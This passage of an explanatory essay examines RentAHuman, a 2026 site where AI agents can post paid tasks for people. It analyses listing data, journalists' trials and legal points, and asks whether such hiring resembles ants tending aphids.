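People might still be useful to AI agents for work that needs a body. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that RentAHuman, a site where agents can post paid tasks for people, opened in early February 2026. According to one founder's profile on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, the site had 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks, but neither figure measures how many tasks people finished.

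For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 task listings publicly visible on 20 February. Posters submitted 204 of them through the ordinary web page and 99 through channels meant for software. These figures don't show how many listings came from agents, because a person can use the software channels and a program can operate the web page. The site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from the software channels. Workers therefore had no reliable way to tell whether an agent was hiring them.

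| Status of listing | Number |
|---|---|
| Open | 168 |
| Cancelled | 50 |
| Worker assigned | 39 |
| Marked completed | 37 |
| Partly filled | 9 |

Only two of the 37 listings marked completed had a recorded worker, and people rather than AI agents may have posted both. Posters could close a task without hiring anyone, so the "completed" label isn't evidence that anyone did the work or was paid. The listings offered 12,049 places in all. Mehta and Deshkumar give inconsistent totals for the places filled, but even the highest is below 3% of those offered. The site was about two weeks old and its records may have missed some work, so these figures describe a slow start and don't show what such sites could become.

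The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* summarises a similar experience, a two-day trial by Reece Rogers of WIRED. He offered to work for $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him, and he earned nothing from the tasks he applied for. One agent offered $110 for delivering flowers and marketing materials to the AI company Anthropic on behalf of a start-up, which looks more like publicity for the start-up than work an agent needed done. heise online's *Rent a human* also reports that people write some of the requests and that some nonsense tasks seem intended to add to the hype.

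The clearest sign of software using human labour is seven listings that asked workers to phone an organisation and send the answers to a web address connected to a program, which could use them without anyone reading them. A person may still have designed the process and chosen the questions.

JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person. Any money an agent spends therefore belongs to a person or company. A completed task would show that a person could do something the owner's software couldn't, or do it more cheaply. It would not make the worker a tended partner, since a client who pays for one delivery doesn't need to keep the courier fed and housed. Hiring the worker repeatedly at wages that covered living costs would be closer to tending. The median price offered was $25 per worker, usually for a single task.

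Offenberg's experiment with honey and aphids suggests a harder test. Researchers could give agents access to a machine that does the same work as people for less money, and count how many agents still hire people. Agents told to save money would presumably choose the machine, so researchers would also have to vary the instructions to separate the agents' behaviour from their owners' wishes.
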